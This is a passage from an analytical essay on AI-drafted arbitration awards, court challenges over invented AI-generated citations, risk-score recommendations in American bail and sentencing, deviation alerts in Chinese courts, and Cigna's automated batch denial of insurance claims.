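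The AAA developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026). (Two construction lawyers writing in Law360 in 2025 put the number at about 1,400.) Experts labelled further examples, and construction lawyers and arbitrators tested the drafts. This training should make the drafts resemble what AAA arbitrators would write, which is presumably what the customers want. The drafts could also repeat any mistake those arbitrators made regularly. Courts will have corrected few such mistakes, since they rarely consider whether an award is right.

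All the published savings are the AAA's own estimates. In its question sheet, the AAA reports that results in "early testing" came 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but doesn't say how many cases it tested. It also told Akin that it expects a typical case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40–50%, which is about twice the time saving found in testing. The larger figure is a projection, so the smaller one is probably the safer guide.

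In March 2026 the system still handled only two-party, documents-only construction disputes, with expansion expected later that year, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026). The AAA has published no figures on how many cases the system has handled or how often arbitrators change its drafts.

The second omission matters more. Much of the cost of a documents-only case is presumably the arbitrator's time, so a saving of a third or more suggests that arbitrators spend much less time on each file. The system may be doing the tedious work, or arbitrators may have stopped checking closely. A record of what they changed, and whether any change altered who won, would help show which.

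The AAA says that accountability stays with the human arbitrator, who must catch and correct any mistake. Akin points out that the AAA's rules exclude arbitrators' liability. A careless reviewer might lose future appointments but wouldn't have to compensate the plasterer. (Arbitrators who write their own awards under those rules have the same protection.)

### The arbitrator who wanted to finish before a trip

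John LaPaglia, a consumer, lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the online game shop Steam. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, alleging that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role to Artificial Intelligence". The arbitration was an ordinary one under the American Arbitration Association, and neither side had agreed to have AI draft the award.

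SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* summarises LaPaglia's evidence. The arbitrator had issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over Christmas and New Year. LaPaglia said it contained facts that neither side had put in the record, including some about the game platform Roblox. Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025) reports that the arbitrator had also allegedly told the parties that he used AI to write articles and wanted to decide quickly because of a trip to the Galapagos. LaPaglia's side had also asked ChatGPT who wrote the award, and it answered that AI probably had.

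That last piece of evidence is nearly worthless, because a chatbot cannot reliably recognise AI-written text. That weakness is partly why The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called the claim "iffy". The trip and the quick award suggest haste, but a hurried lawyer can write two pages a day without AI. The facts from outside the record are better evidence, since an arbitrator should decide on what the parties presented. But one who followed the games industry could have added Roblox from memory.

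The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without weighing any of this, because there was no federal question and the amount in dispute was below the $75,000 needed for the other route into federal court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. The underlying dispute was about antitrust law, but under a Supreme Court precedent the judge could not rely on that dispute to find a federal question, according to LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026).

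The plasterer's claim is for $40,000. The AAA built its system for low-value disputes, so many people who lose in it would face the same obstacle in federal court. They might still be able to go to a state court.

### A Quebec award with invented authorities

The Quebec Superior Court did decide the question in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), which Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the first publicly reported case of its kind. The dispute was about a missed deadline. A care home called Osman had signed agreements with a public health authority in August 2019 but received no residents until July 2022. It wanted about $1.2 million for the time its beds stood ready.

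The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under the agreement, the home had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but the association representing it did not send one until August 2024. An arbitrator heard both sides for half a day in July 2025, and a month later he dismissed the claim as too late.

The home and its association first argued that the deadline was unlawful, because Quebec law forbids contracts from changing the time limits for bringing a claim. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this because a Quebec court can't cancel an award over an arbitrator's legal error, even if the decision is "surprising, or even legally tenuous". He also noted that the province's Court of Appeal had upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract, so the arbitrator's conclusion was at least defensible.

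Their second argument was that AI had written the award. Quebec's list of reasons for cancelling an award doesn't mention AI, but it does include failure to follow the agreed procedure. A harmless breach of that procedure isn't enough under Sheehan's test, which depends on whether the breach was significant, whether it undermined the integrity of the arbitration, and how far it affected the award.

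He gave several reasons why delegating the decision breaches the procedure. The parties had picked this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to his decision. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations confidential, so that the award reflects only their opinion. Writing reasons is also part of deciding, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.

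That last reason applies especially to language models. An arbitrator who struggles to explain why a claim is too late may start to doubt that it is, but a model asked to justify the same conclusion will write a confident explanation, so the arbitrator gets no such warning. Sheehan would still let arbitrators use clerks, research assistants and translators, as long as the arbitrators remain responsible for the drafting.

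The health authority objected that nobody had offered expert evidence of AI use, but Sheehan inferred it from the footnotes. The arbitrator's own analysis cited three court decisions and an arbitration award that don't exist, and an article that nobody could find. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. A labour tribunal decision with a number similar to the missing award's does exist, but it concerned a deadline in a statute, so it didn't support the arbitrator's point about deadlines in contracts.

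These were the only authorities supporting the arbitrator's reasoning. The award's other references were in his summary of the parties' arguments. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and had "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". He cancelled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose another arbitrator.

The footnotes show that the arbitrator didn't check his sources, but they are weaker evidence about who decided the case. He may have left the hearing sure that the claim was too late, and then asked a chatbot to find authorities and write up the result. The Colombian judge's ruling stood because he had decided the case before he consulted ChatGPT. Sheehan didn't need to establish the order of events, because in his view an arbitrator who delegates the reasons has delegated part of the decision.

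Sheehan's finding that the breach probably affected the result is also open to doubt. He thought an arbitrator who had studied the decisions properly might have reconsidered. That's possible, especially since another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue. But the real Court of Appeal decision that Sheehan cited supports the same conclusion as the invented ones, so a new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again, this time citing a real decision.

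Sheehan limited the ruling, suggesting that an award with a few false references, or one in which AI played a minor part, might survive. He also suggested that a court with wider powers of review might uphold a decision that was correct despite the breach.

### What the parties agree to

Parties who opt into the AAA's system have agreed to an AI draft, so the draft can't itself be a breach of procedure, whereas the parties in Quebec had agreed to a decision by a particular person. Michael Broyde and Yiyang Mei argue in *Don't Kill the Baby!* (2024) that US arbitration law already lets parties agree to appoint an AI as the arbitrator, because arbitration leaves them free to set their own standards of fairness.

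This is a good argument when two companies understand what they are choosing. A company could presumably trade the right to an answerable office, which Thomas Smith defends, for a cheaper result. The plasterer may have even more reason to do so, because if ordinary arbitration would use up much of the $40,000, the realistic alternative to an AI draft may be to drop the claim. Akin lists fewer abandoned claims as one of the system's possible benefits.

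AAA customers have agreed to an AI draft that a human arbitrator reviews, not to a decision by AI. An arbitrator who signs the draft without adopting its reasoning hasn't given them the review they agreed to. The Law360 article predicts that losing parties will argue about whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment. A lack of independent judgment is much harder to prove than secret use of AI, because an arbitrator whose award matches the draft word for word may have read a good draft carefully or may not have read it at all.

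The parties also have to agree without knowing how often arbitrators change the drafts. A builder with fifty disputes a year can learn from experience how the system tends to treat late work or missing paperwork, but the plasterer, who has only one, can't. Lawyers expect companies to start writing consent to AI into their standard contracts, which could give the builder much the same advantage as a company that tests several models before it drafts a Choice of Model clause. Letting each party opt out once a dispute arises would largely remove that advantage, and the Law360 article suggests that some clauses will allow it.

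Even if both parties consent freely, a court might refuse to enforce an AI-drafted award. Countries enforce one another's awards under the New York Convention, a treaty that covers awards "made by arbitrators" and lets a court refuse any that violate its country's public policy. Akin thinks that a human signature reduces the risk of refusal but may not remove it. The parties' choice also affects people who never opted in. Human arbitrators wrote the 1,500 awards that the AAA used for training. If most small construction cases move to AI drafts, future versions of the system will have few new examples of a person working through such a case from the beginning.

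### Whether checking a summary is enough

Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks of the University of Amsterdam argue that a judge who uses a model only for summaries can still lose some judicial perception, the ability to notice the facts that matter in a case and give them due weight. A judge needs this ability before any question of discretion arises. The abstract of their article appears in Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026).

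The paper works through three invented cases in which judges use different AI tools. It concludes that the tools might sharpen a judge's perception, but are more likely to draw attention away from the particulars of a case or entrench the judge's existing bias. If this happens across a judiciary for long enough, the paper predicts that judges will lose their skill at perceiving these particulars and the public will see the courts as less fair. Because the cases are invented, they illustrate how this might happen without measuring how often it does.

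The AAA's check on summaries partly addresses this worry. The plasterer knows the job best and will probably notice if the summary leaves out the week when the builder turned off the heating. The homeowner whose claim summary omitted a hospital stay had no chance to check it. Parties can now also edit the list of issues, which helps because a summary can include every fact and still put the important one in the wrong place.

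But the parties can only check for what they already think is important. An experienced arbitrator looking through the photographs might notice a damp patch above the cracks and ask about a leak that neither side had mentioned. An arbitrator who starts from an approved summary and a finished draft may not look closely at that photograph, which is one of sixty attachments. Both parties could honestly confirm that the summary is accurate, because neither had noticed the damp patch.

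(A model might also spot the damp patch when a tired arbitrator would miss it. It can go through all sixty photographs as carefully as the first.)

The draft is a separate problem, because the arbitrator reads the evidence knowing which side the draft favors. The parties can't correct for that by checking summaries. As with judges, a dated note would help if the arbitrator wrote it from the original submissions before opening the draft. This would reduce the promised savings, and the parties to a $40,000 dispute might reasonably prefer to keep them.

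Courts don't yet seem to treat the way a tool presents a file as delegation. In the Quebec case, the health authority cited rulings about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that lays out visa applications for Canadian immigration officers. Sheehan distinguished those rulings because the evidence showed that officers, not the software, had made the decisions. Van Domselaar and Banks could accept that and still ask what the officers had stopped noticing once they read each application as a row in a spreadsheet.

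### Delegation that leaves no trace

In *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision*, the Canadian technology lawyer Sookman (2026) calls the invented authorities in the Quebec award the "smoking gun". Without them, the challenge would almost certainly have failed. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if there were no such obvious mistakes.

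Judges hearing an ordinary appeal can check a decision against the evidence and the law, so they can correct a mistake even if they never learn that a model wrote the decision. A court asked to cancel an arbitration award usually can't do this, because the parties chose arbitration partly to avoid a second round of argument. An award that misreads the contract in fluent prose, with real citations, will therefore usually stand, whether a person or a model misread it. The court could intervene if it knew that the arbitrator had handed over the decision, but the best evidence of that would often be a mistake about the facts or the law, which the court usually can't review.

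Confidentiality makes detection harder still. An arbitrator's deliberations are secret, so the losing side can't simply demand the chat history. Most awards are also private, so if one system drafted hundreds of them and misread the same standard clause each time, the losing parties would have no easy way to find one another.

Better models will remove the remaining clues that an arbitrator signed a draft without reading it. Suppose arbitrators secretly sign 50 unread AI drafts in a year when one draft in five contains an invented case. A few years later they sign 200, and one in a hundred contains an invented case. Courts could catch about ten of these awards in the first year and two in the later one. Anyone counting cancelled awards would think the problem had nearly disappeared, although arbitrators had signed four times as many drafts without reading them.

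In Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026), practitioners linked AI to a rise in attempts to overturn awards and to changes in arbitration rules. Quebec's courts issued guidelines in September 2026 restricting their judges' use of generative AI, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). Such rules depend heavily on the honesty of the people who must follow them.

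Arbitrators may also become less suspicious of AI drafts as they get used to them. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (American Arbitration Association, 2026) reports on a survey by the association and the legal research company Jus Mundi, in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who didn't. Regular users may have learned from experience that the tools are good, or people who already trusted AI may be more likely to use it. Neither explanation would show that regular users still check AI's work carefully.

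The AAA can find out more easily than any court whether an arbitrator read the file, because the draft and the final award both pass through its platform. It could tell the parties what the arbitrator changed and how long the original documents were open. But this would expose part of the arbitrator's deliberations, whose secrecy was one of Sheehan's reasons for forbidding delegation. Publishing only yearly totals would avoid that, but a losing party couldn't use them to prove that nobody had read the file in their case.

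## Courts where judges must explain departures from a recommendation

The American Arbitration Association doesn't publish how often its arbitrators change an AI draft. Researchers know much more about American criminal courts, where many judges set bail or sentence defendants after seeing a computed recommendation. The judges often depart from it, which is the best evidence available that officials don't automatically defer to machines.

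These courts also help to test the one-sided duty to explain, under which only those who depart from a machine's recommendation must give reasons. Smith expects this duty to wear judges down. It is usually light or absent in the United States and heavier in China, although it's unclear exactly how heavy.

### How a score becomes a recommendation

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the person will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can accept a promise to return or require money bail, and people who can't pay bail stay in jail. A risk score estimates how likely someone is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

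Most risk scores are checklists. The designers use old cases to find which facts tended to come before a missed hearing or a new arrest, and give each fact points. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a checklist that Kentucky used until 2013. It ran from 0 to 24 points, mostly for a person's criminal record. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. A court employee told the judge the level by telephone, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

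The score predicts what people may do, but someone still has to make the normative judgment of how much risk to accept. In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. That covered 90% of defendants, but judges had been granting such release to only 32%. Albright calculates that to match the judges' existing practice, the law would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. The checklist was the same with either cutoff, so the legislature's choice of 14 reflected its view about bail.

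Courts also use scores in sentencing, where the best-known ruling is *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge had mentioned Eric Loomis's high score on COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker keeps the formula secret, when sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the company had calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such a score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required the report containing the score to carry warnings about the score's limits.

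The court also required judges who use COMPAS to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. This is nearly the reverse of a one-sided duty to explain, because judges who follow the score must give reasons. In practice it probably restrains them little, since a sentencing judge can almost always cite the seriousness of the crime or the defendant's record. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) observe in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that American courts have placed little restriction on these tools.

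### Kentucky judges and the two-word excuse

Kentucky's law created a one-sided duty to explain, but a judge could satisfy it by saying something like "flight risk" to the employee on the phone, and many did. The share of defendants released before trial rose by 4 percentage points, but it would have risen by 37 if all judges had followed the recommendations, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018).

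The share released without posting bail rose by more, about 13 points, presumably because many of those people would otherwise have paid. But more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Megan Stevenson, the law professor who measured it, told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

Albright's study covers the period up to June 2013 and shows that the recommendation had an effect while it lasted. Judges already knew the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law changed, so in most cases the law added only advice on what to do with it. Albright compared cases on either side of the 14-point line, before and after the law, and found that the advice alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% among cases near the line. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk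 was clear without a score.

The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though it told them nothing new. Albright's explanation is that it gave them someone else to blame. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 25% chance that a defendant will get into trouble if released. A release that goes wrong would bring the judge 10 units of public criticism, so the expected criticism from release is 2.5 units. Setting bail that the defendant can't pay brings 2 units, because hardly anyone notices an unnecessary detention, so the judge sets bail. But if the legislature has recommended release, the judge can point to that when a release goes wrong, which halves the criticism to 5 units. The expected criticism from release falls to 1.25 units, so the judge releases the defendant even though their estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

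Conversely, a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain will look worse if that person commits a crime than a judge who received no recommendation.

Judges also used their freedom unevenly. In a 2019 study of Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation of leniency for moderate-risk defendants who were Black than for those who were white. Stevenson, quoted in Criminal Legal News, said that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants. Such a minimal duty to explain does nothing to prevent this, since a judge can say "flight risk" about anybody. People who want to preserve human judgment have to accept that it will sometimes be prejudiced.

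### Why Virginia's judges ignored the score

Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for drug, theft and fraud offenders in 2002, intending to keep the lowest-risk quarter of them out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just below the cutoff with those just above it, since the two groups should differ little except in the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

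The recommendation influenced judges, but they gave an alternative punishment to fewer than half of the people it covered. They also seemed to use the score less over time. Overall incarceration for these offences didn't change, because shorter sentences for people with low scores offset longer ones for people with high scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Many of these departures were deliberate. Young people reoffend more often, so youth adds points to the risk score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the incarceration rate of young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. It rose by 4. A researcher who grades judges only on predicting crime would count that mercy as a mistake, but the judges may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that a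 19-year-old deserved another chance.

Virginia also provides a rough comparison between a recommendation that judges could ignore without explanation and one that they couldn't. Judges must give written reasons for sentencing outside the guideline range, and about 80% of sentences overall stayed within it. A low score widened the range to include alternatives to jail but kept the ordinary sentence inside it, so judges could ignore the score without giving reasons, and they usually did.

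The paperwork may not explain that difference, because the guidelines were largely based on sentences Virginia's judges had already passed, and most judges would have stayed close to them anyway. Career pressure doesn't obviously explain it either. Virginia's legislature reappoints judges every eight years, and in 2009 it began formally considering how well they complied with the guidelines, but compliance stayed at around 80%, where it had been since 2000.

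(The state used a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the top of the recommended range. Sentences for rape fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected lenient judges from political attack, much as Albright thinks the recommendation did in Kentucky.)

### A trial that hid the score from half the cases

A judge who agrees with a machine three times out of four isn't necessarily deferring to it, because the judge might have reached the same decisions alone. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), made it possible to distinguish the two. Clerks calculated a score called the Public Safety Assessment for every person arrested, using age and eight facts about criminal history. A formula then turned the score into a recommendation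 for cash bail or for a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return. The judge received a printout of the score and recommendation only if the case number was even.

The first year produced 1,891 cases:

| | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Judge was more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
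| Judge was harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All departures | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in about 75% when shown it, so seeing it changed roughly one decision in eighteen. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* confirms that the officials who set bail there don't have to follow the recommendation.

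It is harder to tell whether the score made the decisions better, because nobody knows what a person in jail would have done if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, address this by comparing the cases where the judge saw the score with those where the judge didn't. A coin flip decided which cases went in each group, so both should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature. If fewer people in one group were released this way and then offended, the judge must have required bail from more of the would-be offenders in that group. This method can't count all the mistakes in either group, but it can estimate the difference between the groups. The study found no significant improvement from showing the judge the score.

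They also estimated that the recommendation, if it had decided every case, would have imposed bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. So would Llama 3, a language model from 2024, deciding from the same facts. These are interim results from one county, but the random assignment makes them more convincing than any comparison of courts with and without a score.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a risk tool, objects that many researchers assume "with no empirical basis" that officials rely on such tools uncritically. The American evidence largely supports this objection. It also counts against the gradual disempowerment argument's premise that officials who get recommendations stop forming their own view. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges relied on the score less over time, whereas the argument implies that they would rely on it more.

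### Whether overrides do any good

Judges can keep their independence and still use it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

A fair test has to separate a judge's skill from the judge's strictness. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the researchers compare the judge with a hypothetical rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. If fewer of the judge's defendants miss court or face a new arrest, the judge has done better than the rule. Some people whom the rule would release were in jail, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved. They could do this because cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released almost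 everyone below a given score.

On average, the judges' discretion raised missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding it at random. The remaining 10% beat the score. Their backgrounds were similar to their colleagues', although fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford. The judges who did worse than the score gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to detain unrelated defendants with low scores after seeing a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

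Courts would struggle to limit overrides to the best judges because, even after three years of data, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably who the best are. A court can know that one judge in ten adds value by overriding without knowing which one.

Dane County seems to point the other way, since its judge did better than the recommendation. Part of the explanation is probably that the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the judges ranked people by risk. The Dane County comparison also counted the recommendation's strictness against it. A checklist can rank defendants better than most judges do and still come with a cutoff that sends too many of them to jail. That would be a reason to delegate the prediction and keep the choice of cutoff with someone who can answer for it.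 (It wouldn't settle what to do about the 19-year-old, because mercy towards the young changes who should go free as well as how many.)

### From scores to written reasons

These studies tested simple scores. There is reason to expect more deference to a system that writes, mainly because disagreeing with it takes more work. A Kentucky judge could override a score with two words, but a judge who rejects a ten-page draft has to write another ten pages, or at least find the draft's error and fix everything that follows from it. Even without a rule requiring judges to explain only their departures, the judge has that burden, because the draft already gives reasons for one outcome and the judge has to supply them for any other.

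A rating of "moderate risk" with no explanation also doesn't address the argument that a defendant is young, has a job and turned himself in, so a judge who finds that argument persuasive has nothing to rebut. A language model can discuss all three points and explain why they aren't enough. It can also weigh youth the way judges prefer, which would remove one of the main motives for departing from recommendations in Virginia. Some of the resulting deference would be deserved, but judges may find it hard to tell how much.

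Bail judges also had the advantage of experience. They made the same short decision many times a week, could see the few facts behind the score, and had formed firm habits before courts introduced it. An official who starts the job when AI already writes the drafts will have no such habits to go back to.

Other findings should carry over fairly well, because judges will still have goals that a recommendation ignores and will still worry about blame. The Llama 3 comparison doesn't show how reasons affect a judge, because the judge never saw its explanations. A court could test this by extending the Dane County design to three groups of cases, in which the judge gets no recommendation, a bare recommendation, or the same recommendation with a page of reasons. If the judge departed much less often in the third group than in the second, and the extra agreement didn't improve the decisions, the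 reasons would be causing deference that the quality of the advice didn't justify.

### Similar cases and deviation alerts in China

Chinese courts have pursued consistency for years under the slogan "same case, same judgment". They have good reasons to, since the country has a huge number of judges of varying experience, and a strange judgment can be a sign of bribery or of pressure from a local official. If an official asks for a favour, the judge can refuse by saying that the system will flag the judgment.

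In July 2020 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, required judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, including when a case has no clear legal rule, when it is going to a committee of senior judges, and when a court leader asks for a search. The judge records the results in the case file. Judges should normally follow "guiding cases", a small number that the highest court has selected as models. Most other cases are only for reference. If a party relies on a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why, so on paper judges have to explain a decision to follow the case as well as a decision to depart from it.

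The pressure on judges who depart comes from another rule, which since 2015 has let court leaders supervise a case whose outcome might conflict with earlier judgments in similar cases. They can't change the result themselves, but they can ask the judge to report on the case and can send it to the court's adjudication committee, whose decision binds the judges who heard the evidence. A judge whose draft is consistent with earlier judgments is less likely to face this supervision.

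Deviation alerts make departures easier to find. The software compares a draft judgment with the outcomes of earlier cases that look similar, and warns the judge if the draft falls outside the usual range. Suppose most people who stole goods of a certain value got between eight and fourteen months in prison. A judge drafts a sentence of four months because the defendant stole medicine for a sick child and has since paid for it. If the software compares only the value of the goods and the defendant's record, it will flag the draft. In some versions, such as one developed for courts in Jiangsu province, the warning can also go to the judge's superiors.

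Courts have since begun using language models for more of the writing. In June 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began using a system based on a language model, which the court says helps with 85 steps, from the first filing to the draft judgment. The Supreme People's Court released a national legal model that November. Similar-case searches have also expanded, because since 2024 judges have had to check a new national database of selected cases when deciding a case.

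In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued a general rule on AI. Under the rule, AI must not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes, and its output is for reference only. Judges may stop using it at any time, apparently without giving a reason, and remain responsible for their decisions. But the rule also allows courts to use AI output as a reference when supervising judges, and it encourages them to develop deviation alerts. A division head who received the same alert as the judge could still ask the judge about it.

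### What officials claim and what the rules require

In July 2022, the *South China Morning Post* gave a much stronger account of China's system, reporting on an article by a technology official at the Supreme People's Court. According to the newspaper, judges had to consult AI on every case, and any judge who rejected its recommendation had to write an explanation for the record. The official also credited the system with cutting judges' workload by more than a third.

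That would be the clearest example anywhere of a one-sided duty to explain, but it is best treated as an official's claim. The search rules published by then covered only some kinds of case and concerned earlier judgments, and the December 2022 rule lets judges decline AI help altogether. Local courts may well demand more than the national rules do. Officials who build such systems have an incentive to describe them as complete and used everywhere, and the workload figure comes from the institution that runs the project.

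The published rules and the launch of particular systems are much easier to establish than what judges do when an alert appears. No Chinese court seems to have run a counterpart to the Dane County trial, which would mean letting half of the judges' drafts go through without an alert. Without such a trial, a fall in unusual judgments could mean that judges are correcting mistakes, are suppressing justified exceptions, or have learned to describe the facts in words that don't trigger the software.

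There is better reason to think that departing from a recommendation takes up a judge's time and may hurt their career. Chinese courts have long assessed judges on how many cases they close, how quickly, and how often a higher court reverses them, and these assessments can affect promotion. A judge can also be held responsible for life for a seriously wrong judgment made deliberately or through gross negligence. Suppose a judge with 300 cases a year gets alerts in 30 of them, and defending a draft takes half a day. Defending all 30 would take 15 working days that the judge could not spend on other cases. A judge who gives an unusual sentence also has to worry that an appeal court will run the same search and find the same pattern.

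This makes the American finding a poor guide to China. American judges could go back to their old habits partly because nobody with power over them was watching each departure.

### The tool or the penalties around it

The clearest evidence on what makes judges defer comes from elections. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. The tool hadn't changed, and the judges are unlikely to have trusted it more for only a few weeks. But a release that went wrong could do a judge more harm just before the vote. Missed hearings and new arrests barely changed, so the extra deference did little for the public.

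Penalties don't fully explain the effect of recommendations. In Dane County, a recommendation with no penalty attached still changed about one decision in eighteen, and Virginia's judges didn't visibly react when compliance became part of their reappointment. A recommendation can also have a large effect inside a hierarchy. Albright cites a study by Hausman of US immigration detention, where the release rate fell by half after officials removed "release" from the recommendations a risk tool could give. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not account for the whole drop. The officers also worked under supervisors, who became more likely to overrule a decision to release someone.

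On balance, the penalties for departing from a recommendation seem to matter more than the tool when the tool is a simple score. Judges who can depart easily do so often, for good reasons and bad ones. The distinction between penalties and tool is less useful when a system drafts the whole judgment, because having to rewrite the draft is itself a penalty for departing. A court that buys such a system imposes that penalty on its judges even if it promises them complete freedom.

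A court could reduce the imbalance by asking for a short reason in every case, including those where the judge agrees with the recommendation. The judge would have to write it before opening the draft, as with an arbitrator's dated note. That would take time in thousands of routine cases where the recommendation is fine, and busy judges might soon settle on a stock phrase, as they did in Kentucky. To save time, the court could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, whether or not the judge agreed, and withhold them from whoever decides on promotions.

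## Health insurers that automate coverage decisions

American judges can usually override a risk score easily. Doctors who decide claims for American health insurers have less freedom to override software, because their employer chooses it, counts the cases they close and saves money when they deny a claim. Some of this software is far simpler than a language model, and one system is little more than a lookup table. Its simplicity makes it easier to see how little a doctor may have to do before an insurer calls a decision the doctor's own.

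### What "medically necessary" means

Under their contracts, American insurers generally pay only for treatment that is "medically necessary". A common definition requires treatment to meet accepted medical standards, to suit the patient's illness, and to cost no more than an alternative that is likely to work as well. Whether the alternative would work as well is a clinical question, but how much extra pain or risk a patient should accept to save money is a value judgment that medical training doesn't settle.

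Under the Medicare Act, Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65, covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where many patients recover after leaving hospital, only if the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and, "as a practical matter", has nowhere else to get it. Suppose an 84-year-old woman with a broken hip could have her therapy at home if her husband, who is 86, lifted her out of bed each morning. A physiotherapist can judge whether she needs therapy every day. Whether the insurer should count on her husband is a normative judgment, though it will probably appear in her file as a medical one.

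A coverage decision starts when a patient's doctor either asks the insurer to approve treatment in advance, called prior authorization, or provides the treatment and sends a bill. Software or a nurse screens the request. If the insurer might deny it on medical grounds, a staff doctor, called a medical director, is supposed to review the case. The patient can appeal to the insurer and then, under many plans, to an outside reviewer.

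The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes four levels of appeal in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. An independent organisation reviews the denial and, if asked, reconsiders it. The patient can then appeal to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. Meanwhile, a patient in a nursing facility often has to pay for the care or go without it.

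### Denying claims fifty at a time

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna's staff had drawn up a list of tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which the company would pay for each. According to company documents and former employees, it worked like this:

1. A doctor's office sends Cigna a bill with one code for the test and another for the diagnosis.
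2. Software looks for that pair of codes on the list.
3. If the pair is there, the software can approve the claim automatically.
4. If the pair is missing, the software puts the claim in a batch for denial.
5. A medical director signs the whole batch electronically, without opening any patient's file.

A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny fifty claims. According to Cigna's records, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000, which would have taken about six years of full-time work at six minutes each, the time the handler of the burst-pipe claim would have.

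Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews came after treatment, so no one lost care. That may be true, but a patient whose claim is rejected can still be billed. Healthcare Dive reported that patients sued Cigna in California that year, and that Cigna defended PxDx as a standard review similar to those of other insurers.

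Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the PxDx list, told ProPublica that small claims used to cost more to review than to pay, so the company paid them. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying for every use of a certain test for nerve damage. It added the test to the list after estimating that this would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

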